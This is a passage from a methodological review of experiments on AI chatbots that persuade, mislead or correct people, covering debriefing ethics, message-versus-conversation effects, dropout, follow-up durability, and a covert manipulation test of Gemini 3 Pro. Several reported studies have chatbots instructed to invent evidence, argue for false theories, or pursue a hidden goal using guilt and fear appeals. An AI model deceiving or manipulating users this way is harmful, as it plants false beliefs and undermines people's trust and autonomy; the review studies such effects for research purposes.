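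| | Headline experiment | Social chatbot study |
|---|---|---|
| Told people that some information was false | Yes | Yes |
| Identified the false statements | No | Yes |
| Gave the correct facts | No | Yes |
| Let people ask questions | Only by email | Yes |

The first correction lowered belief in the false statement by 2.79 points on a seven-point scale when it came from Drew, 3.00 when it came from Dr. Kerry and 2.61 when it came from the web page. Sen and Lee call the three equally effective, but their tests used data from only 102 people, and a true difference of about one point is possible with groups that small. Everyone received a correction, so some of the drop may have come from being asked twice. The large final debriefing came after the last rating, so its effect is unknown, as is the effect of the single line in the headline experiment.

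People rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, and at about 4.8 when someone else corrected it. Sen and Lee therefore recommend self-correction. That is good advice for a company whose chatbot has made an honest mistake, but a researcher who has built a chatbot to deceive people has no reason to protect its reputation. In Study 1 of the conspiracy experiments, the misleading conversation raised people's trust in AI. The researchers did not ask about trust again after the correction, so some people may have left with an accurate view of the theory but too much trust in chatbots.

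### Is it right to mislead people for research?

The best argument for these experiments is that researchers cannot measure how far AI misleads people without letting it mislead some. Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2022), in *Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research*, also point out that people see misleading claims in the media all the time, and that it is unclear whether seeing one once changes what they do. The conspiracy experiments showed, usefully for companies, that one added instruction greatly weakened the case for a false theory without weakening the case against it, and that safeguards that seemed adequate did not stop most of the models.

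A false belief acquired in a study might affect how a participant votes or whether they accept a medical treatment, and they might pass it on to people who never agreed to take part. Participants who feel tricked may also come to distrust researchers. Falsehoods from a chatbot are harder to correct than those in a printed story, because the chatbot fits its case to the reasons a person has just given and researchers can't know in advance which falsehoods it will use. Researchers therefore can't prepare a standard sheet that corrects them all, and a second chatbot that reads the transcript may miss some.

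The three studies also differed in what they told people beforehand. The consent form for the conspiracy experiments warned that information might not be accurate. Participants in the headline experiment were told only that the questions would be about their attitudes to information and AI systems. Sen and Lee gave no warning because real chatbots make mistakes without announcing them. Warning people respects their right to choose, but it may make them more sceptical than they would be at home, in which case the experiment would underestimate the danger.

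An ethics committee at MIT exempted both the headline and the conspiracy experiments from full review, classing the headline work as a "benign behavioral intervention". That label is easier to defend for an item about a plane's black box than for false reports about politicians, especially when the debriefing doesn't identify which reports were false. Limited debriefing is common. Greene and colleagues reviewed 346 papers on misinformation and found that 27 per cent reported any debriefing and only one had measured whether it worked. Researchers may debrief people more often than they report, since 73 per cent of the authors who answered a survey said that they had done so.

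Greene and colleagues recommend using invented or low-risk topics where possible. Brellin is safer than a real medicine because nobody can buy it. But researchers can't use an invented product to test whether a chatbot can change beliefs people already hold, so some questions require real topics. In those cases, Greene and colleagues advise researchers to list every falsehood the person saw, explain why it is wrong and check that the person has understood. They also advise against correcting claims the person never encountered, because this would only cause confusion. False probes and foils count as claims the person has encountered.

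By this standard, the conspiracy experiments did well for people whose chatbot had argued for a theory and less well for the others. In Study 1, 11.8 per cent of the claims made against the theories were also false, because the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence for either side. The people who read the arguments against a theory received no corrective conversation, so they may have left with a more accurate view of it but also a few made-up facts supporting that view. In Study 4, the researchers corrected both groups, and the people whose chatbot had argued against the theory kept their more accurate view.

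Another recommendation is to let people withdraw their data once they know about the deception. This could bias the results, because the people who feel most foolish may be the most likely to withdraw. If 5 per cent of a group had moved by 45 points on average and all of them withdrew, the measured effect would be about 12 points instead of the true 13.6. Researchers can report how many people withdrew so that readers can judge how large the bias might be.

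Participants who close the browser between the persuasive conversation and the correction are harder to protect, because they have seen only the false case. Greene and colleagues suggest a prominent exit button that leads to the full debriefing. For studies with several sessions, they also suggest giving everyone who took part in the first session a link to the debriefing.

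## One AI message compared with a conversation

In the experiments on conspiracy theories, chatbots talked with people over several messages. Testing would be much easier if a single message had the same effect, because reading it takes less time than a conversation and every participant could see the same words. Costello and Pennycook found in *Just the Facts* that one message lowered belief in a conspiracy theory about four-fifths as much as a conversation did. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that conversations about politics were clearly more persuasive than single messages. In both papers, the difference between a conversation and a single message was about three points out of 100.

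### One reply or three

In the second of Costello and Pennycook's two studies, 903 Americans each named a conspiracy theory and rated a language model's one-sentence restatement of it, much as in the experiments above. The analysis includes only people who rated it 50 or more out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to have a three-round conversation in which GPT-5.2 argued against the theory, to read a single message from the same model, or to have a conversation about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs. Everyone then rated the same sentence again.

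| | People | Before | After | Fall | Started above 50 and ended below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 336 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| One message | 364 | 80.8 | 69.1 | 11.8 | 16.8% |
| Unrelated conversation | 203 | 80.6 | 79.2 | 1.4 | 1.5% |

Compared with the unrelated conversation, the message had 79 per cent of the full conversation's effect, with a 95 per cent interval from 58 to 101. The message may therefore have been as effective as the full conversation, or only about three-fifths as effective. The estimated difference between the two was 2.8 points, smaller than the 4.6 points that the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting. The study's statistical model gave a 97 per cent probability that the conversation was better, but only a 7 per cent probability that it was better by more than 5 points.

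The message was much more personal than a leaflet because GPT-5.2 was given the person's own reasons. The model also received nearly the same instructions as in the conversation, so the message was roughly equivalent to the first of the conversation's three replies. It contained 19 factual claims on average, compared with 44 in a whole conversation. The conversation's advantage could therefore come from the chance to answer back or from reading more. Testing a single message as long as all three replies would help to separate these explanations.

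Some of the theories were not clearly false. A model with web search classified 73 per cent of them as false or mostly false, and 10 per cent as plausible or mostly true. The 663 people with false or mostly false theories matter most for a test of false beliefs. Among them, the conversation lowered belief by 14.0 points more than the unrelated chat did, and the message lowered it by 12.4 points more, which is 89 per cent of the conversation's effect.

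### Persuasion without facts

The first study had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4. Costello and Pennycook changed a standard conversation one feature at a time. In the table, a positive difference means that belief fell further than after the standard conversation. The differences adjust for people's first ratings, so they don't exactly match the falls. The last column gives the difference that each comparison had an 80 per cent chance of detecting.

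| Version | Fall in belief | Difference from standard (95% interval) | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 | | |
| No facts or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) | 4.7 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) | 6.2 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) | 6.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) | 6.3 |
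| People warned of the AI's aim | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) | 5.8 |
| Belief rated earlier | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) | 5.9 |
| Evidence left out of the rated sentence | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) | 6.0 |

Only the version without facts was detectably weaker. Its instructions ruled out counterevidence, alternative explanations and reasoning of any kind, although the AI still had to say that it thought the theory was false. The AI used stories, comparisons and appeals to feeling instead. It told one believer in the Illuminati that the world was like a potluck dinner where thousands of guests each bring a dish without coordinating. These conversations averaged 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

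Some of the small remaining fall of 3.8 points may not be due to the AI. This study had no unrelated conversation for comparison, and in the second study belief fell by 1.4 points without any argument. The result also can't show whether facts, sources or logic mattered most, because the instructions removed all three at once.

The smallest detectable differences between the standard version and the others are 53 to 63 per cent of the standard fall, so a feature responsible for a third of that fall would probably have gone undetected. But the data make it unlikely that any of these features was responsible for more than half of it.

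The shorter replies contained about a third fewer claims, and the interval suggests that shortening them lost at most about 1.5 points. This is some evidence that extra reading doesn't fully explain the conversation's lead over a single message in the second study. But that study used a different model, and its single message contained less than half as many claims as the conversation.

### Two checks on the rating

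The last two versions in the table tested the measurement itself. In the standard procedure, people described their theory and answered a second question about the evidence for it before rating the theory. Listing the evidence might make people notice how weak it is, or make them more confident in the theory. Either effect would shift the initial rating, which the researchers used as the baseline for measuring change.

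One group therefore rated the theory before the second question. Their mean rating was 82.5, compared with 80.5 in the standard group, which could be a chance difference, and their belief then fell by about as much as the standard group's. This check covers only part of the problem, because people had already been asked for reasons in the first question. The sentence they rated was also shorter, averaging 22 words instead of 32, since the model had only one answer to summarise. Everyone still gave a rating before the AI's first reply, so the check can't be used to tell whether doing so affected how people responded to the argument.

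The other check tested whether people lowered their ratings only because a supporting detail was wrong. Suppose the sentence they rate is "The Moon landings were faked, because the flag moves as if in a wind," and the AI explains that a horizontal rod held the flag out. Someone could then lower their rating because the part about the flag is wrong, while remaining certain that the landings were faked. For one group, the researchers told the model to leave such evidence out of the sentence. Belief in this group still fell by 13.3 points, so people were not merely conceding a detail.

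### Messages and conversations about politics

About 42,000 people in the UK took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' three experiments, many of them more than once. A chatbot tried to persuade participants to adopt a position on a political issue. In two of the experiments, some people instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. The table compares these results with those of Costello and Pennycook's second study. The detectable differences for the political experiments are 2.8 times the published standard errors, the usual multiple for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference.

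| | Effect of the message | Conversation's lead (95% interval) | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 | 10.3 | 2.8 (−0.1 to 5.7) | 4.6 |
| Politics, GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.9 (1.5 to 4.4) | 2.1 |
| Politics, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.6 (2.6 to 4.7) | 1.5 |

According to the paper, the conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than the message, but its lead of 2.94 points is 48 per cent of the message's 6.1-point effect. The conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive than the message.

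The studies differ mainly in precision. Conversation's lead of about three points was statistically clear in the political experiments because they were much larger. The political messages had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect, which is within Costello and Pennycook's interval of 58 to 101 per cent, so the true shares could be the same.

Costello and Pennycook's message was tailored to reasons that the person had just written down, so it already did part of what a conversation does. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving the AI personal information made political conversations only 0.43 points more persuasive. But that figure may understate the value of tailoring a single message, because in a conversation the AI can find out what someone thinks by asking.

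Length may matter too. The political conversations averaged seven turns and were compared with a 200-word message, which left more room for improvement than comparing three rounds with one full reply. The single message about conspiracy theories contained 19 claims, while the average political conversation contained 5.6. The two teams extracted claims differently, so only the rough contrast is reliable.

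The topics and outcomes also differed. The conspiracy believers initially rated their belief in a claim at about 80, and evidence in a single reply could often refute it. The political participants rated their agreement with statements about an assigned issue, and such opinions depend on values as well as facts. Someone can come to support a policy without changing any factual belief, so a shift in agreement isn't evidence of a false belief.

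The conversation's advantage in politics did not last. A month later, the effect of GPT-4o's conversation was 3.2 points (interval 2.1 to 4.2) and that of its message was 3.0 (interval 1.5 to 4.5). Whether a study finds that the format matters can therefore depend on whether it tests people the same day or a month later.

Facts also helped to persuade people about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the AI one of eight sets of instructions. The set that emphasised facts and evidence worked best, shifting people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But it also made some models less accurate. With the newer of two GPT-4o versions, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78 per cent under the others.

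The falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. Telling another model, Llama 3.1, to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers measured political agreement, so their results can't show how many of the inaccurate claims people believed.

### Participants choose what they read

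Participants' questions steer a conversation, so test items written in advance can miss falsehoods that come up, as in the experiment on political knowledge. This matters especially because a conversation may mislead people more than a single message does. In *Slip Through the Chat*, the misleading chatbot distorted people's recall more than the misleading summary did.

Participants also influence how much they read. In the political experiments, people could stop after two turns or continue for up to ten. Those who continued may have been unusually interested or hard to convince, so comparing long and short conversations partly means comparing different people.

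Two studies differ on whether additional factual claims make an AI more persuasive. Across 1,963 conversations about conspiracy theories, Costello and Pennycook found that an additional specific factual claim made practically no difference to how far belief fell (−0.003 points). Hackenburg and colleagues compared randomly assigned sets of instructions and found that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The results may differ partly because a participant who keeps objecting can draw more facts from the AI and still not change their mind, which would hide the effect of facts in the first analysis. The second analysis avoids this problem, but an instruction to use facts also changes the style of the replies, which could itself affect persuasion.

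### When more people leave one group

In Costello and Pennycook's second study, 18 of 354 people (5.1 per cent) started the conversation but gave no final rating, compared with 3 of 367 (0.8 per cent) in the message group and 5 of 208 (2.4 per cent) in the unrelated conversation. Five of the 18 had received no reply from the AI, so some of the dropout was technical. But if annoyed believers are the most likely to leave a conversation, those who remain will be easier to persuade, and the conversation will seem more effective than it is.

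The remedy is to analyse everyone in their assigned group, whether or not they finished. This requires an assumption about the missing ratings, and Costello and Pennycook treated people who left as not having changed their belief. The conversation's effect, measured against the unrelated chat, then fell from 13.2 to 12.5 points, while the message's effect stayed at 10.3. The researchers rightly conclude that both effects are robust, but the conversation's lead over the message shrank by almost a quarter, from 2.9 to 2.2 points.

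Dropout can't explain the conversation's whole lead. If the 18 people had started at about 80, like everyone else, and had all ended at 100, the average fall after a conversation would still have been 12.8 points, compared with 11.7 after the message. In the political experiments, the same assumption of no change moved the conversation's lead only slightly, from 2.9 to 3.1 points with GPT-4o and from 3.6 to 3.4 with GPT-4.5.

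Assuming that participants who drop out did not change their beliefs is cautious when researchers want to show that a correction works. In a test of a misleading chatbot, the same assumption can understate the harm, because someone who leaves halfway may already have formed a false belief. Researchers could offer full payment to dropouts who give one last rating, then report the results under several assumptions about those who don't respond.

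Analysis by assigned group also includes people who typed one word per turn and people whose chatbot ignored its instructions. Excluding them afterwards would make the groups differ in ways that random assignment was meant to prevent. Researchers can safely exclude people for something that happened before assignment, such as a first rating below 50.

### Probes written from the transcript

A test of a conversation still needs the same core set of probes for everyone, developed with a pilot and foils as for a single text. The sentence in *Just the Facts* is a personal version of such a probe. The model wrote it before the arguments began, so people who had the unrelated conversation could also rate their own theories.

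Researchers need a second set of probes, based on what the AI said, to cover falsehoods it introduces later. Automatic fact-checking, as in the conspiracy experiments, can help find these falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims in a similar way. On a sample of 198 messages, the automatic accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. This agreement is good enough to find likely falsehoods, but a person should check each one before it becomes a probe marked "false".

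A conversation may contain too many falsehoods to ask about each one. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, roughly nine or ten of them inaccurate. Asking about a random few of the inaccurate claims, rather than the most striking ones, gives a fair picture of the rest.

These probes have no first rating, because nobody knew beforehand what the AI would say. The comparison has to come from other people. Participants can rate false claims from their own conversation and from someone else's, and people who talked about an unrelated subject can rate the same claims. For Brellin, the results might look like this:

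| Who rates the false claims | Mean credence |
|---|---|
| People whose chatbot made them | 52 |
| People whose chatbot made other claims about Brellin | 41 |
| People who talked about something else | 38 |

Reading a particular claim added 11 points, and talking about Brellin at all added another 3. Every claim appears in all three rows, so differences in how plausible the claims are don't distort the comparison. Researchers must make sure the second group's chatbot never made the same claim. They should also put these probes after the core set, since a probe can suggest a falsehood.

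The average rise in credence per false claim leaves out how many false claims the chatbot made. A chatbot that makes ten false claims that each raise credence by 11 points does more harm than one that makes two such claims. Researchers should report both the average and the number of false claims for each group.

### Replaying a conversation to someone else

Researchers can also show one person's conversation to other people. These readers see the same words but can't influence the conversation, and many of them can read one transcript and answer the same probes. Comparing readers with the people who held the conversations shows what taking part adds. If people who only read all three of GPT-5.2's replies changed their minds as much as people who talked with it, the additional text would probably explain why the conversation had a larger effect than a single message.

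Someone who reads a replay of another person's conversation cannot take part in it and also loses some of the tailoring. The AI's replies answer the first person's reasons, so a reader with other reasons may find them less convincing. Matching people who believe the same theory reduces this problem but works only for common theories. Across Costello and Pennycook's two studies, about 280 people named a theory about the assassination of President Kennedy, while only ten named chemtrails.

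Researchers should choose the transcripts at random from everyone they assigned to a conversation, including people who left early. Otherwise readers would see only conversations that patient people finished.

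## Repeat tests days and weeks after AI corrections

A change of mind measured minutes after a conversation may not last. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI moved people's attitudes by 12.9 points on the same day, but by only 1.9 points when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. Few studies of belief include tests that late. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* covers 361 effects of repetition on belief. Of these, 273 come from tests within a day and only 41 from tests after more than a week.

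Three experiments retested people over several weeks after an AI had corrected them. In the experiment with the best comparison group, just over half of the AI's effect remained after two months.

### Psychology myths after two months

Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, had 375 people rate their belief in 16 psychology myths from 0 to 100, such as the claim that we use only 10 per cent of our brains. They then randomly assigned them to three groups of 125. One group discussed the myth they believed most strongly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to refute it over three rounds. Another read a textbook-style passage about their myth, and the third chatted with the AI about a neutral subject. Everyone was asked to rate the myths again immediately afterwards, after 10 days and after two months. The table gives the mean belief in the chosen myth among people who answered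 every time.

| | Before | Straight after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI discussion of the myth | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Neutral chat | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |
| Neutral chat minus AI discussion | | 33.1 | 27.4 | 18.3 |

The AI's effect shrank by about 15 points in two months. About 5 of those points came from belief rising in the AI group, and the other 10 came from belief falling in the neutral group, which had received no correction.

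Regression to the mean probably explains much of that fall, because the researchers had picked the highest of each person's 16 ratings. In a pilot, ratings of the same myth ten days apart correlated at 0.73 on average. If the average rating of a myth is 60, people who first rated it 89 should average about 81 the next time (60 + 0.73 × 29). This drift is barely visible in a retest minutes later, perhaps because people remember the number they just gave. Without the neutral group, the AI would have seemed to lower belief by 34 points after two months, when its effect was about 18.

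After adjustment for first ratings, the AI's lead over the textbook passage was 9.8 points immediately afterwards and 8.1 points after two months. The later estimate was less precise, with an interval from −1.1 to 17.3. Corbett and Tangen conclude that the AI and the passage had converged by two months because the difference was no longer significant, but the estimated lead had shrunk by only 1.7 points.

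### Health claims in two wordings

People who answer the same question again may just repeat the answer they learned. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (Rani, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) therefore used two questions for each of ten false claims, such as that vaccines cause infertility. Agreeing was the right answer to half of the questions, so agreeing with everything did not raise a woman's score. For Brellin, the pair might be "Brellin helps people fall asleep sooner" and "People who take dummy pills fall asleep as quickly as people who take Brellin."

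The participants were women in Delhi, most with little schooling, who watched a 12-minute AI-generated video that refuted all ten claims. The presenter spoke the same words in both versions of the video, but looked like a local health worker in one and Western in the other. The women answered the same five questions before the video and at every later session. They also answered five new questions straight after the video, five more at two weeks and the last five at three weeks. A comparison group saw no video and took part only once.

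Scores ran from −1 (full agreement with the misinformation) to +1 (full rejection). On the repeated questions, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.32 with the local presenter and from 0.14 to 0.20 with the other. A rise of 0.12 is about the same as moving one step on a five-point scale on one of the five questions. Three weeks later, the women's scores were still above their first scores, by 0.14 with the local presenter and 0.07 with the other.

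This looks like complete retention, but nobody retested the comparison group, so practice or outside information could have kept the scores up. The answers were also very unstable, correlating at only 0.24 between sessions. The local presenter's advantage was 0.10 right after the video, had disappeared at two weeks, and was 0.13 at three weeks. Researchers who stopped at two weeks would have concluded that the advantage didn't last.

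The results on unfamiliar questions were less encouraging. Straight after the video, women who had seen the local presenter scored 0.12 above the comparison group on these questions. But they had already been 0.16 ahead on the familiar questions before watching. When Rani and colleagues adjusted for such starting differences, the advantage on unfamiliar questions disappeared. The same imbalance inflates the paper's claim that the local presenter reduced misinformation belief by 30 per cent. These women moved about 15 per cent of the way from their own starting point to full rejection.

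Each set of unfamiliar questions was used in only one session, so a change in results between sets could reflect either the passage of time or a difference in difficulty. Researchers can avoid this by giving half the participants one wording of the questions first and the other half a second wording, then swapping the wordings at the retest.

### Corrected claims, unimproved judgement

Learning that one news item is fake may not make someone better at recognising the next. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) ran sessions at the start of their study and after two and four weeks. In each session, people judged whether four illustrated news items were real or fake, discussed them with GPT-4o and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

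The discussions raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, but people got no better at judging items without help. Before the discussions in the last session, their accuracy was 6.8 points lower than before those in the first (interval −15.3 to 1.7). On the new items that followed each discussion, accuracy fell by 15.3 points over the four weeks.

The researchers warn that AI may damage people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term. That goes beyond the evidence, because no group did the same task without AI. Tiredness or boredom could have lowered accuracy at the end of a session, and the unaided scores at the start showed no clear decline. The study also can't show that the corrections lasted, because the 21 points come from ratings made in the same session. In later sessions, people also judged two items from the previous one, which could have tested this, but the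 researchers left those items out of the accuracy analysis.

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that did have a comparison group. The researchers showed people in the United States, India and Singapore genuine photographs with false captions. A chatbot's corrections improved judgement slightly on the day, by about 0.07 points on a five-point scale. Among the 2,142 people the researchers could follow for a week, the chatbot's advantage fell by 0.10 points, enough to eliminate it, although the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

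In the American sample, people who received any kind of correction improved by roughly half a point more than the comparison group on items they had seen the week before, but not at all on new ones. Jaidka and colleagues attribute this to practice. But the comparison group had also seen its repeated items before, so practice alone should have helped it equally. Memory of the specific corrections seems a better explanation.

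### Forgetting the reason for doubt

Belief usually fades after people read a persuasive text, but it can grow. The sleeper effect is a delayed rise in persuasion that occurs when people remember a message but no longer connect it with their reason for doubting it. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) traces the idea to research on American soldiers in the Second World War. Researchers questioned soldiers either five days or nine weeks after the showing of an army propaganda film. The difference between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks.

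The first explanation was that people forget the untrustworthy source of a claim. Later experiments found that people could still name the source, so researchers proposed that the link between a claim and its source weakens in memory, until people think of the claim without thinking of the source. In their review, Kumkale and Albarracín found a stronger effect when the message and the reason to doubt it both had a strong initial impact, and when the reason came after the message.

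A debriefing after a chatbot's false argument fits those conditions rather well, because participants read a strong case and learn only afterward that the chatbot was unreliable. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* raises the same worry about warning labels on fake news, since readers who see a story again may no longer connect the label with it. A debriefing that only discredits the chatbot seems most likely to wear off, because it gives people no facts about the claim itself. Greene and Murphy's debriefing, which did give the facts, still worked a week later.

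To detect a sleeper effect, researchers need to compare readers with people who never read the text. Suppose readers of the Brellin answer learn that it was misleading, and their mean credence is 42 that day and 48 a month later. The readers' 6-point rise fits a sleeper effect if non-readers stay at 40, but not if non-readers also rise by 6 points, perhaps because of advertisements for similar supplements.

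Comparison groups don't remove every outside influence. Reading about a myth can make people curious enough to look it up, but chatting about cats doesn't prompt the comparison group to do so. Whatever the myth readers find then becomes part of the measured effect. Once people have finished all their ratings in the last session, researchers can ask whether they looked anything up.

### Separating fading from practice

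Taking a test helps people remember the material, so the first test can make a belief or correction last longer. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* cites a meta-analysis in which testing beat rereading by 0.41 standard deviations when the final test came within a day and by 0.69 when it came later.

Fazio, Hong and Pillai (2023), in *Combatting rumors around the French election*, measured how taking a quiz affects later memory of fact-checking articles. Half of their participants took a quiz right after reading, and everyone who returned took it a week later. People who first took the quiz after a week got 18 percentage points fewer details right than people who took it immediately. Those taking it for the second time scored 11 points higher than the first-timers that week, so retesting the same people would have shown a loss of only about 7 points.

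The quiz did not preserve the correction's effect on belief. Over the week, belief in the rumours rose by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, whether or not people had taken the quiz. But everyone had rated their belief straight after reading, so the experiment can't show whether that first rating affected the second.

Finding out requires a delayed-only group, which reads the text but answers nothing until the follow-up. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to read the Brellin answer or not, and to answer twice or only after two weeks. These are their mean credences in the claim that Brellin helps with sleep:

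| | Straight after | Two weeks, second test | Two weeks, first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the answer | 55 | 50 | 45 |
| Did not read it | 40 | 42 | 40 |
| Effect of the answer | 15 | 8 | 5 |

The effect was 15 points on the first test. On the later test, it was 8 points among people who had taken the first test and 5 among those who had not, so the real loss was 10 points, not the 7 seen among people tested twice. The last two columns show that taking the first test raised later credence by 2 points among non-readers, perhaps because the claim had become familiar, and by 5 among readers. The 3-point difference is the part of the answer's effect that practice preserved.

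If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 800 people taking the relevant tests to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 10-point fading effect. They would need about 8,700 to have the same chance of detecting the 3-point practice effect. Most researchers should therefore use delayed-only groups to keep practice from distorting their estimate of fading, but should not expect to measure practice precisely.

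### People who don't come back

Some participants don't return for retests, and they may differ from those who do. In the myth experiment, 11 per cent of the AI group, 8 per cent of the textbook group and 20 per cent of the neutral group had dropped out by two months. Corbett and Tangen found that those who dropped out had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show what the dropouts believed later.

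If the 14 people who dropped out of the AI group had all returned to their original belief of about 91, and the 25 who dropped out of the neutral group had ended up like those who stayed, the AI's effect at two months would fall from 18 points to about 14. The effect would disappear only under an absurd assumption, such as that all 14 ended at 100 and all 25 at 0.

*Just the Facts* treats everyone who dropped out as unchanged, which isn't always the most cautious choice over a long interval. In the myth experiment, this method would estimate the AI's effect at about 17 points instead of 14, because it would also keep the neutral group's dropouts at about 89, while the neutral participants who stayed had fallen to about 75.

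The other two experiments lost people in more damaging ways. The four-week study recruited 105 people, of whom 28 dropped out and another 10 failed attention checks, leaving 67. The video study randomly assigned 583 eligible women, but only 467 completed the first session. The comparison group then lost 23 of its 107 women to dropout or inattention, compared with 10 of the 360 who had seen a video. These uneven losses may help explain why the groups differed before the video began.

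When few people return for follow-up, researchers sometimes check whether those whose beliefs changed most on the day still differ from the others. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) used this method after conversations about the assassination of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist, and cautions that the result is not a causal effect. For example, if someone hears a convincing news report just before the second rating, the report could lower both that rating and the follow-up rating, and the change would be wrongly attributed to the conversation.

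### Why false beliefs rarely get a long follow-up

Researchers who deceive people usually correct them the same day, as with the corrective conversations about conspiracy theories. That protects participants, but it means no one can see how long the false belief would have lasted. Most long follow-ups therefore concern true corrections, and we can't assume that a falsehood lasts equally long. It may fade sooner because people run into evidence against it, whereas they may hear the truth about a myth again from a teacher or a newspaper. But a false claim about an obscure product may never be contradicted, while a correction has to compete with a belief held for years.

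The exceptions measured false memories, political opinions and moral judgements rather than belief in a false claim. The robbery experiment tested memories after a week, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested opinions after a month. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 people discuss moral scenarios with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their judgement. The 47 who returned about two weeks later had moved no closer to their original ratings. The published procedure doesn't mention a debriefing.

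That result may overstate how well persuasion lasts. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the middle of the scale and for strictness when it was below, so it always pushed ratings the way they would tend to drift anyway through regression to the mean. The main comparison can't rule this out, because the control scenarios mixed high and low first ratings, whose drifts would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that did rule it out.

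Researchers can use longer delays when the invented facts are harmless. A false claim about the colour of the trams in an invented town, for example, would be even safer than one about Brellin. But participants would have no reason to think about the trams again and would find nothing about them elsewhere. The belief might fade unusually fast because they never use it, or last unusually long because nothing contradicts it.

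Short delays let researchers debrief people before they leave. *The continued influence effect and situation models* filled a 45-minute delay with arithmetic, reasoning problems and passages from *The Great Gatsby*, so that the immediate influence of a source's credibility could wear off before the test. A test after 45 minutes can show which beliefs vanish as soon as the conversation ends, but not which would fade over a month.

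For longer delays, participants can agree at the start that some of the information may be false and that they will learn which parts after the last session. The consent form must say this clearly, even though it may make people more sceptical. Jaidka and colleagues write that they withheld the full debriefing for a week so that it would not act as a second correction. If so, the comparison group, which had received no corrections, spent that week without learning which captions were false. But another passage in the paper describes debriefings at the end of both sessions, and the first of these would have spoiled the follow-up.

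Even with consent, a delayed debriefing is unsuitable for false claims that people might act on in the meantime, such as that sodium bromide is safe to eat. Researchers should also set a date for debriefing everyone, including people who skip the last session.

Some studies present the falsehood last, after any delay, so that people can be debriefed right away. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* gave people a message meant to protect them against misinformation, then showed them a misleading petition about climate science immediately, about 10 days later or about 30 days later. This design measures how long the protection lasts, but it doesn't measure how long a false belief lasts.

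Researchers can also debrief people on the day of the study and test them again a month later, alongside a group that never saw the false claim. The retest would show whether the debriefing had worn off, and researchers could then give a second correction to anyone who had gone back to the false belief.

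## A manipulation test of one model with 10,101 participants

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's test of one model, Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The chatbot changed people's minds about public policy and investments more often than one-sided information cards did, but it had no consistent advantage with health supplements. Most of the questions asked for opinions or preferences, so the study measured influence rather than false belief as such.

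### A hidden goal, with and without manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, one for each combination of subject and country. Participants first answered a question on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they said which of two invented supplements they preferred.

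The researchers then randomly assigned people to three groups. Two groups discussed the subject with Gemini for at least five exchanges, without being told that the researchers had given it the goal of moving them towards one option. In one of these groups, the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear ("explicit steering"). In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone ("non-explicit steering"). The comparison group turned over cards that favoured one option. Because all three groups received persuasion, the results show how Gemini compared with one-sided cards and don't measure its total effect.

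Everyone gave a second rating after the chat or the cards. People who had started neutral or on the side of the goal counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the goal's end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. People who had started on the other side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint, so a move from 49 to 51 counted but a much larger move from 10 to 49 did not. The count of correct beliefs in the sycophancy experiment has the same weakness.

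The percentages below follow from the published counts. The odds ratios compare each chatbot group with the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Told to manipulate | Odds ratio, goal only | Odds ratio, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 | 1.46 |
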